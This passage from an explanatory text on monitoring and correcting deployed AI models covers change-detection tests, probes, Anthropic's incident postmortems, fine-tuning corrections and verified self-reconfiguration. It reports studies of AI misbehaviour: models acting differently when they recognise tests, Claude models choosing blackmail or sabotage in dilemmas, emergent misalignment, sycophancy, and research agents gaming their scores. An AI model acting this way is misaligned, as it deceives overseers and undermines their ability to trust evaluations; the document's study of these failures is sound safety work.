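graded answers before the change and as many after it. This is 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200. For a fall of half a percentage point, from 95 to 94.5 per cent, the number is about 31,000.

Asking the same questions in both rounds reduces the number needed to detect a change, because both rounds are then equally hard. If 3 per cent of the answers go from right to wrong and 1 per cent from wrong to right, about 780 questions are enough to detect the drop in accuracy. However, the tester learns only about those 780 questions.

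Testing an unchanged model daily at the 5 per cent level produces about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold reduces that number, but detecting a real change then requires even more answers from the model.

Monitoring deployed models costs money. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost five dollars a day.

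### Has the model changed?

Checking whether a model is still the same takes much less work than checking whether it is still good. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the first check as a two-sample test. A tester collects answers from a reference model and from the service, or from the same service on two dates, and tests whether both samples could come from the same distribution. The test compares answers position by position and checks whether answers from different samples differ more than answers within one sample.

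*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this test on unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave statistically different answers from the official versions on two sets of hard questions. A service that passes may still be serving a different model from the one it advertises, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

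Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues test whether a deployed model has changed by comparing the log probabilities it returns at different times. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because the server processes many requests together and the mix affects the rounding, so the tester averages several replies in each sample. If "Yes" averages −0.10 in the first sample and −0.14 in the second, and "No" averages −2.40 and −2.30, the differences are 0.04 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.07. To find out whether 0.07 is unusual, the tester repeatedly splits all the replies into two random groups and counts how often the groups differ by at least that much.

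They compared this method with two others on 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. The table gives each method's AUC for telling altered models from unaltered ones, and the cost of testing one model every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What the tester compares | AUC | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
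| Model equality testing | Answers of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Tracking log probabilities is clearly cheaper than asking algebra questions, but it may not be more accurate, because the two methods' margins of error overlap. It could detect even a single step of further training.

Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues applied the method to 189 real services and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights. They had no independent record of actual changes, so they set a very high threshold of 12 standard deviations above the service's recent average. This reduces false alarms but probably misses smaller changes.

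Only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that needs only the text of the answer. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. The service's temperature setting, T, controls how random the choice between them is. If the first token's logit exceeds the second's by Δ, the model picks the first with probability

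1 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>)

At a tie, Δ is 0 and each token appears half the time. If a tiny change in the weights raises Δ to 0.01, the first token appears 99.995 per cent of the time at T = 0.001. For a prompt with a clear favourite, say Δ = 2, the model gives the same reply before and after the change, so the change can't be detected from the reply.

The researchers found tied prompts by sending short random prompts three times each at zero temperature and keeping those that got different replies. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding makes them common, and the researchers found at least one on up to 78 per cent of 131 services. In tests on altered models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 to reach 0.88.

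Taking only three new replies per prompt keeps the test cheap but makes a single prompt unreliable. When two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model returns the same one all three times in a quarter of cases (2 × ½³), which looks just like a change. Chauvin and colleagues used five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. In 23 days they found eight changes across 53 services.

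A changed distribution can mean better answers, worse answers or a new graphics-processor driver, and none of these tests can distinguish between them. The tests can also miss real changes. Log-probability tracking checks only the first token, so it would miss a setting that affects only where long answers are cut off. A provider could also evade it by recognising the prompt "x" and returning stored probabilities, although this would risk the provider's reputation.

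### Probes on live activations

An operator with access to the activations can run probes, such as the early-failure probe described above, on every request. A probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but when the event it detects is rare, most of its flags can be false. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary requests, then in a million requests it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms. Only about one flag in 112 is right. Blocking every flagged request would annoy many innocent users, so it is more sensible to send the flagged requests, about 1 per cent of the total, to a slower and more accurate check.

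Those error rates were measured on labelled examples and may not hold for live requests, which may be longer, in another language or written to evade the probe. An update can also break the probe, because the new weights may move the information it reads to a different direction in the activations. The operator therefore has to test the probe again after each update, which is almost five times a day at Cursor's pace of one version every five hours.

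Ready-made labels for activations need the same caution. As a group, the 26 features that McKenzie and colleagues linked to restarts were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages as in ordinary answers. The researchers first called them "off-topic detectors" but dropped the name after reviewers objected, partly because the automatically generated descriptions of such features are often wrong. An engineer who picked a single feature by its description could end up monitoring something else.

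### A model's reports about its own state

A model's reports about its own state are another possible sensor. Claude Opus 4.1 occasionally reported concepts that researchers had injected into its activations, which suggests that activations can influence what a model writes about itself. Such reports would be convenient because anyone can ask for them.

The restarts of Llama-3.3-70B suggest how well this works without special training. As an alarm for steering, restarts caught only 7.4 per cent of steered answers, but gave no false alarms in 7,892 unsteered ones. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.04 per cent. If steering affected one answer in 10,000, a million answers would produce about 7 correct alarms and possibly as many as 380 false ones.

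The alarm also gets less reliable in a severe disturbance, when the operator needs it most. McKenzie and colleagues varied the strength of the steering and found that restarts were most common slightly below their standard strength. With stronger steering, the model's answers degraded into repetition and it recovered less often. An induction loop in the road doesn't share this flaw because it is separate from the traffic lights it helps to control, whereas a model's report comes from the same network as the fault.

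Rivera and Africa found that training can improve the figures considerably. But they trained their models to report steering, so the result is weak evidence about reports on anything else.

A tester also has to rule out that the model merely read its own text, as McKenzie and colleagues found for most restarts. The simplest precaution is to ask for the report before the disturbance can affect the text. If the model has already written three paragraphs about body positions, its report adds nothing that a reader couldn't see.

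### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how these sensors can fail in practice. The weights stayed the same, and all three faults were in the software that served the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 4 September; on all platforms by 18 September |
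| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Token selection | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the likeliest token | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

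The history of the token-selection fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped a token. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes.

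Complaints rose on 29 August, but at first nobody connected them with that day's load change. Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed contradictory.

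Recovery makes a robust system harder to observe. If a model corrects a wrong character two lines later and still finishes the task, the final score stays the same even though the fault remains.

The misrouting would also have been hard to detect statistically while it affected few requests. If it spoiled one in ten answers that would otherwise have been right, misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests would have lowered accuracy from 95 to 94.92 per cent. By the formula above, Anthropic would have needed about 1.3 million graded answers before the change and as many after to detect that drop. With 16 per cent of requests misrouted, 3,700 each time would have been enough. An hourly change test would often have missed the fault too. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, all 24 of a day's requests would have reached the right servers on 82 per cent of days.

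The repair took several attempts. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two issues. Three days later it added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic then wrote more sensitive evaluations, began running them continuously on the live systems, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also switched to the exact method of finding the most likely tokens, even though it was slightly slower. It still asked users to report problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of software against a known correct result.

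Hearn has a point. It is hard to judge whether an answer is good, but the most likely token must always be among the candidates, and a program can check that without graded answers. The check would have to run under live conditions, though, because the bug appeared at some batch sizes and not others.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later it happened again. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced a month of complaints to three changes in the software around its models:

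- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long waits had made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
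- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had expected the first problem, because its tests had shown slightly weaker results with less reasoning. It judged the gain in speed to be worth it, but users disagreed. Its tests did not detect the other two problems, despite several weeks of checks on the new instruction. One evaluation showed a drop of 3 per cent only later, when engineers removed the instructions one line at a time and used a wider set of evaluations.

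The company had started investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reports that the company rejected suggestions that it had not been transparent with users.

A change test on the models would not have caught the problem, because their API was unaffected. Catching it would have required testing the whole agent in sessions with a break of more than an hour, and few test suites include such breaks.

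### When the test changes the behaviour

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. An engineer therefore can't always assume that an AI model would have behaved the same way unobserved, as they can with traffic counted by an induction loop, which doesn't affect the cars.

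Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks but never in a task it recognises as a test. If it recognises three quarters of the test tasks, the tester will measure a rate of 0.5 per cent. A larger test, even one of 100,000 tasks, will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 2 per cent.

To check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, evaluators can copy real requests and add a sentence stating that this is a test to a random half of the copies. Any difference between the halves is then due to the sentence. This is better than comparing tasks in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, because tasks that look artificial may also be easier, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. However, the experiment measures how the model reacts to an announcement, which may not be how it reacts to clues it picks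 up itself. Evaluators can reduce those clues by making test tasks so similar to real requests that a separate classifier can't tell them apart.

The system being tested can differ from the one in use even if the model doesn't recognise the test. Anthropic's token-selection bug behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were on. During the Claude Code episode, staff were using versions in which two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the public version. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues noticed that many services behave differently at zero temperature than just above it, and suspect that the software has special rules for zero. Zero temperature is a natural choice for testers who want repeatable answers, but few users may encounter the behaviour it produces.

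### What practitioners report as unsolved

Rao and colleagues work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Their report collects opinions and does not test any method, and some of the opinions predate both Claude episodes.

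Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six areas, from whether a system still works as intended to its effects on society. They describe several unsolved problems, including detecting drift, keeping logs across many machines, recognising deceptive behaviour and capturing how people and AI systems influence each other over time. They also found no agreement on how often to measure, who should do it, or how much to automate. They conclude that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage.

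Another complaint was that companies share too little about their data, model components and incidents. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues had this problem when they asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of those two, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. Together AI, by contrast, publishes a log of its changes, which confirmed one of the eight changes in the later study. On 29 January 2026, the company had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

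## Correction: changing a deployed model and checking the change

A correction is an action taken to fix a fault, together with a diagnosis, a predicted effect and a test of both. Restarting a server clears many different errors, so an operator learns almost nothing about the cause when a restart works. But if the operator suspects a memory leak and predicts that memory use will climb by 200 megabytes an hour after the restart, measuring it can show that the suspicion was wrong.

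### Predicting the effect of a change

An engineer can often calculate what a change to the traffic lights at a crossroads will do. Suppose 18 cars arrive from the north in every 90-second cycle, the green phase lasts 30 seconds, and one car crosses every two seconds. Only 15 cars get through, so the queue grows by 3 per cycle. A green phase of 38 seconds lets 19 through, so the queue shrinks by 1 per cycle, but the cross street loses eight seconds, or room for 4 cars. This prediction is specific enough to check, though it may fail if a lorry blocks the lane.

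A change of weights is harder to contain. Take a single unit that multiplies three activations by three weights and adds up the products. Question A has the activations (1, 1, 0), and its score is 1 too low. The smallest change of weights that fixes it is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Question B has the activations (0, 1, 1), so its score rises by 0.5, although nobody wanted to change it. Question C, with (0, 0, 1), stays the same. In general, a correction for A changes B's score by this share of the change in A's:

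(h<sub>A</sub> · h<sub>B</sub>) / (h<sub>A</sub> · h<sub>A</sub>)

where h<sub>A</sub> and h<sub>B</sub> are the two sets of activations. In a deep network, changing an early layer also alters the activations in later ones, so this simple formula no longer gives the whole effect. Developers can measure the effect on any question they think of, but users will ask others.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. Other tasks may depend on the same functions. The result of fine-tuning also depends on the model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values because they had previously been trained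 on different documents about how they should behave. An operator who knows only the fine-tuning data can't predict which values a model will adopt.

In *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems*, Weyns, Bäck and colleagues (2022) imagine engineered systems that keep a model of themselves, their goals and their surroundings, and try out changes on it in a sandbox. A neural network has no readable model of itself to experiment on, but a developer can copy its weights exactly, change the copy and test it. The developer therefore works with an exact copy, whereas a traffic engineer's simulation only approximates the crossroads, but the developer's test questions still only approximate what users will ask.

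### What an operator can do

The times in this table are rough, and they leave out the time it takes to find the cause.

| Action | Time to take effect | How to undo it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | Hours to a day | Reinstall the newer version | Everything that changed between the versions |
| Switching models | Minutes, if the other model is already running | Switch back | Every answer |
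| Changed instructions | Minutes | Delete them | Every request that includes them |
| Output filter | Minutes for a new threshold, weeks for a new filter | Switch it off | Answers that the filter flags |
| Activation steering | At once, if someone has found a direction | Stop adding it | Every token it acts on |
| Editing a single fact | Seconds to minutes | Restore the old weights | One fact, if it works as intended |
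| Fine-tuning | Half an hour to days | Restore the old weights | Potentially every behaviour |

A rollback has the most predictable effect because people have already used the earlier version. It also removes every later improvement and brings back old faults. Restoring the weights doesn't cancel a payment an agent has made or delete a misleading note it saved. Switching to a different model avoids the fault only if that model doesn't share it, and prompts that users wrote for the old model may not work as well.

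Instructions are quick to change but may not change a model's behaviour enough. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, tested two remedies on a 7-billion-parameter model that gave in when users wrongly rejected a correct answer. With 20 example conversations in the prompt, it still gave in 35 per cent of the time on new kinds of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent after fine-tuning. The examples in the prompt also made it more likely to refuse to back down when the user was right (2.3 against 1.1 per cent). A stronger model might respond better to the prompt.

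*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on a model's inputs and outputs. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to extract dangerous information from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The refusal rate in live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7 per cent. The filters do not change the model itself, so it remains vulnerable to anyone who can reach it without them.

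Steering is also easy to switch off. The activation capping described earlier did not lower ability scores overall, although models sometimes resist steering.

Model editing tries to change a single fact, such as the name of a prime minister, by calculating a small change to the weights of certain layers. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that such methods succeeded in only 38.5 per cent of cases under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8 per cent in earlier reports, mainly because earlier tests fed the model the correct answer token by token while scoring it. After 1,000 successive edits, the methods failed drastically. Even a successful edit can leave the model inconsistent. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) showed that editing methods often fail to update facts that follow from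 the edited one, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cyberattacks, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testers who only ask for the facts directly would count these corrections as successes.

### Fine-tuning that spreads

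Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model never gave such answers. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so the model seems to have generalised from the harm to an unsuspecting user.

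In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reversed the change and restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. This is encouraging, but the work on forgetting gives reason for doubt, because a tendency can disappear from a model's test answers and still remain in the network.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general abilities. When Zhang and colleagues reused training settings that suited a Qwen model on Llama 3.1 8B, its score on a difficult knowledge test fell from 46 to 12 per cent. Most questions on that test have ten options, so 12 per cent is close to guessing. Devoting 85 per cent of the training data to ordinary examples prevented such a collapse, but the model's tendency to give in to users then fell by little more than two percentage points.

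### When alignment training carries over

A correction can also fail to carry over to every situation it should cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models from 2025 sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. They considered three possible causes: the safety training rewarded such behaviour, other training encouraged it, or the safety training had gaps. They settled on gaps, since nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools.

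They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved:

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas much like the test, in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason more about ethics | About 3% |
| The same approach with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

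The advice data worked with a 28th of the text, although it resembled the test much less. Its quality mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19 per cent when Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave.

Training on near copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. Such training can leave a developer worse informed, because the test no longer detects a fault that persists elsewhere. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

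OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar idea. Documents about misbehaving AIs made a model worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. Whether the documents showed good or bad AIs made no substantial difference on more realistic tests of chats and agents. OpenAI describes these results as early, and they come from a different model and different documents.

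Anthropic has also become more cautious. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had shown, on older models and a limited set of tests, that wider effects are possible. The two findings are compatible, and together with the insecure code result they suggest that nobody can yet predict from a training set how far its effects will reach, so developers have to measure this for each correction.

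### Self-healing machine learning

Rauba and colleagues designed the closest learned counterpart of the organic control loop. They surround a deployed model with a healing mechanism that works in four steps:

1. Monitoring estimates how likely it is that the model has got worse.
2. Diagnosis assigns a probability to each possible cause.
3. Adaptation proposes actions that fit those causes, such as removing impossible values and retraining.
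4. Testing compares the actions on recent data and selects the best.

Rauba and colleagues proved that if the mechanism picks a cause according to the diagnosis's probabilities, and then an action to match, the best diagnosis puts all its probability on one cause. The expected loss is then an average of the losses for each cause, weighted by those probabilities. If the actions for bad data lead to a loss of 0.1 and those for a changed world to 0.3, an even split gives 0.2, certainty about bad data gives 0.1, and certainty about a changed world gives 0.3. The best diagnosis is the one whose actions lead to the lowest loss, and it may not name the true cause.

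Most of their experiments used a simulated task of predicting diabetes. They suddenly changed how patients' data related to the disease and corrupted some values in three columns. The table shows the accuracy afterwards.

| Share of values corrupted | No retraining | Retraining on new data | Self-healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 77% | 95% |
| 5% | 44% | 69% | 90% |
| 20% | 46% | 61% | 70% |

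On five public datasets with corrupted columns, the gain over the best alternative ranged from two or three percentage points on airline data to more than twenty on poker-hand data.

A language model diagnoses the fault from summaries of the data, such as each column's lowest and highest value before and after the change, and suggests causes with evidence. In one case it proposed data-entry errors because the lowest insulin value was negative. The language model treats the damaged model as a black box, so it can locate a fault in the data but not in a network. The researchers planted faults that such summaries reveal, and the diagnosis improved as the corruption became more obvious. None of the other methods in the table cleaned the data, so a simple filter for implausible values would have been a stronger baseline.

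The testing step is the most transferable part. The mechanism acts only if the test shows that an action works better than doing nothing, so false alarms do little harm. In the organic controller, a simulation and the record of past results serve much the same purpose. However, the test needs recent examples with correct answers, which chatbot operators usually lack.

If the mechanism counts as part of the system, this is self-healing in the same sense as for the processors. But it only applies to faults in tables of data, and a chatbot's inputs have no columns with a plausible range of values.

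### Adapting to each stream of inputs

Some methods let a model adapt in use without a diagnosis or correct answers. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) adjusts an image classifier on the pictures it receives to make its predictions more certain, which means lowering their entropy. This helps when fog makes the classifier less certain about pictures that it mostly gets right. But the method relies on the model's own confidence as its sensor. If the model gives "cat" 60 per cent and "dog" 40 per cent, the entropy is 0.97 bits. At 99 to 1 it is 0.08 bits, whether or not the picture shows a cat. A model that answers "cat" to everything with complete certainty has an entropy of 0, the best possible score.

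This collapse happens in practice. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested the leading adaptation methods on long streams of images whose corruption kept changing. All but one eventually did worse than a model that never adapted, including methods designed to prevent collapse. A crude alternative, which adapts but returns to the original weights at regular intervals, did as well as the best of them or better. This scheduled rollback needs no diagnosis and limits how long errors can build up.

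*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes a method that detects when a model is heading for collapse and adjusts the adaptation accordingly, instead of relying on a timer. The method was more stable than earlier ones, so the 2023 ranking is out of date, though a plain reset remains a sensible baseline for any new method. All these results concern image classifiers. Cursor's retraining loop differs because its signal comes from users, not from the model's own confidence.

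### Who should choose the action

AI agents can already choose corrections for well-defined faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults, such as deception and revealing private data, in small open-weight models. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator. For every fault, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen.

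The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers addressed. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each agent score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of all attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. The cheating is a good reason to have one party choose the action and another decide whether it worked.

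Correcting a model is slower than running a system from minute to minute. *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Kara, Mate and colleagues, 2026), a study from Karlsruhe, compared two ways of using a language model to run a system. In the embedded version, the model carries out the analysis and planning steps of IBM's control cycle, and ordinary software does the rest. In the agentic version, the model decides which readings to fetch and when to act. Both versions managed a simulated sensor network, which should save energy and lose few packets. They also managed a computer network infected with malware, where cutting links stops the infection but isolates machines. The baseline was a set of rules written by experts.

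Neither the agent nor the expert rules performed better on every measure. An agent based on Qwen 3.5 lost 6.5 per cent of packets, compared with 11.4 per cent under the rules, but used 12 per cent more energy. It kept about 90 per cent of machines healthy, compared with 81 per cent under the rules, but left fewer links in place. The embedded versions typically lost few packets and used more energy than the agents.

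The differences in speed and errors were much clearer. The table gives median times for all the models tested and error rates for Qwen.

| | Expert rules | Embedded | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | About 2 milliseconds | 1–9 seconds | 11–45 seconds |
| Invalid actions, sensor network | 0% | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Invalid actions, malware | 0% | 43.5% | 90.0% |

Most invalid actions broke a fixed limit. With Google's Gemma model, every rejected action in the sensor network would have raised a transmitter's power above the maximum. A separate check blocked these actions, but it tested only whether an action was allowed, not whether it would help.

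In their abstract, Kara and colleagues also promise a comparison of stability and transparency, and say the embedded version gives more control and is easier to explain. This is plausible, because a person can read that version's analysis and plan separately. But they measured neither property directly, and they acknowledge that their metrics may miss stability and interpretability. They could have started to measure stability by counting how often each controller reversed its own last action.

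They recommend language models only as a fallback where nobody has written good rules. Their models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, so stronger ones may break fewer limits. Even so, the limits and the test of success should be kept outside the model that proposes the action, because that model can be wrong about both.

### An acceptance test for one correction

Suppose a company's chatbot abandons a correct answer in 30 per cent of conversations in which the user wrongly disputes it. The company's diagnosis is that the chatbot's training contained too few examples of an assistant politely standing by a correct answer. To test this, the company fine-tunes one copy on 2,000 such examples and another on 2,000 ordinary conversations. It predicts that the rate will fall below 5 per cent in the first copy and stay near 30 per cent in the second, and it writes down all the thresholds before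 training either copy. If both copies improve equally, the correction may be useful, but the diagnosis was wrong.

The test for the original fault puts the corrected copy through 400 new conversations with a mistaken user. The copy may fail in at most 11 of them, because that is the largest number of failures for which the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate stays below 5 per cent.

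In another 400 conversations, the user is right, and the chatbot is allowed to wrongly refuse to back down in at most 11. Without this limit, a chatbot trained to be stubborn would pass. The company also needs test cases that it didn't write. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that gave in 5.3 per cent of the time on their own unfamiliar cases, but on an established sycophancy test its rate fell only from 68 to 42 per cent. The company might require the rate on an outside test to fall by at least half.

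Checking whether a correction has harmed a model's unrelated abilities takes far more questions than developers often use. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 instruction-following tasks, a method can pass this test despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores on these tasks fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and every method passed. If the training had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of ten falls out of ten would be about one in a thousand (½<sup>10</sup>), but the runs shared the same tasks and so were not fully independent. Zhang and colleagues aimed to lose no more than 1 point, but their margin of error was about 2.5 points.

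The company decides to accept a loss of at most 2 points. It asks both versions the same questions, and expects about 10 per cent of the answers to switch between right and wrong, in either direction, even if ability stays the same. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing a harmless correction, it needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960

questions. With 2,000, the margin of error is 1.4 points. A net loss of 8 answers is a drop of 0.4 points, and the interval runs from −1.8 to +1.0, so the correction passes. A net loss of 20 answers gives −2.4 to +0.4, and it fails.

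The company first releases the new version to 5 per cent of users and keeps the old weights, instructions and software ready. Every day it runs 400 test conversations in which the user is mistaken, and it rolls back if at least 20 fail on each of two consecutive days. At a true failure rate of 2.5 per cent, about 10 would fail each day, and 20 or more would fail by chance on roughly one day in 300, so two such days in a row would be very rare. At a rate of 10 per cent, about 40 would fail each day, and the company would almost certainly roll back within two days. A second trigger covers side effects, such as complaints rising much more than they do among users of the old version. Because the company has agreed the conditions beforehand, software can roll back the model without waiting for a meeting, much as some regulators approve certain changes to medical AI in advance. Afterwards, the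 company repeats the tests on the restored version and deletes any notes that agents saved while the faulty one was running.

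## Guaranteed limits and human control

A company can test a single correction before releasing it. An organic system may reorganise itself at any moment into an arrangement nobody has tried, so its engineers can't test every change beforehand. They can, however, guarantee that each new arrangement meets certain conditions and that people can still intervene.

### A corridor of allowed states

*Constraining self-organisation through corridors of correct behaviour* (Nafz, Seebach and colleagues, 2011) describes the restore-invariant approach. Engineers write down conditions that must hold whenever the system works as intended. Together, these conditions are the invariant, INV, and the states that satisfy it form a corridor. The engineers neither list nor rank these states, so the system can move freely within the corridor. If a condition breaks, the observer/controller searches for a new arrangement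 that satisfies INV. A small program called a result checker tests each proposed arrangement before it takes effect.

The specification for recovery, put into words, is:

always: if INV is false, then eventually (INV or Θ)

Θ is a statement that recovery is no longer possible. The formula includes it because every failure uses up some spare capacity, which eventually runs out. The wording of Θ determines how strong the formula's guarantee is. If Θ can never be true, the system has to recover from every failure, which no real system can do. If Θ only means that the search found nothing, a search that stops immediately also satisfies the formula. A more useful Θ would be "too few working parts remain".

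"Eventually" sets no deadline, so even a recovery that takes a year satisfies the formula. The artificial hormone system gives a stronger guarantee in this respect, because it limits the number of cycles recovery can take.

### Three robots and a broken drill

Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif (2006), in *Formal modeling and verification of systems with self-x properties*, applied the approach to a model of a small factory. Each of three robots can drill a hole, insert a screw or tighten it, using a different tool for each task. Every workpiece needs all three tasks in that order, and carts carry it from robot to robot. Changing tools takes time, so normally each robot does one task.

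Suppose the robot on the right is drilling when its drill breaks. A new arrangement has to meet three conditions:

- no robot has a task for which its tool is broken;
- the robots cover all three tasks;
- the carts visit the robots in the order drill, insert, tighten.

A search program might make these proposals:

| Left | Middle | Right | Carts' route | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten | Insert | Drill | Right, middle, left | Rejected: the drill is broken |
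| Drill | Insert | Tighten | Right, middle, left | Rejected: the order is wrong |
| Drill | Insert | Tighten | Left, middle, right | Accepted |

There are 27 ways to give each robot one task and six routes that visit each robot once, which makes 162 arrangements. Only four of them meet all the conditions.

Güdemann and colleagues used a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, to prove that as long as a correct arrangement is possible, every workpiece eventually gets all three operations, and never in the wrong order. For this proof, they assumed that each reorganisation would produce a correct arrangement if one existed, and did not write a program to search for one.

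### Proving the checker instead of the search

Proving the search program correct would be one way to justify the assumption. In *Ensuring correct self-reconfiguration in safety-critical applications by verified result checking*, Fischer, Nafz and colleagues (2011) proved the result checker correct instead. They left unproved their two search programs for factories of this kind: a general-purpose solver with about 40,000 lines of code, and a genetic algorithm, which improves random guesses step by step and can return wrong answers.

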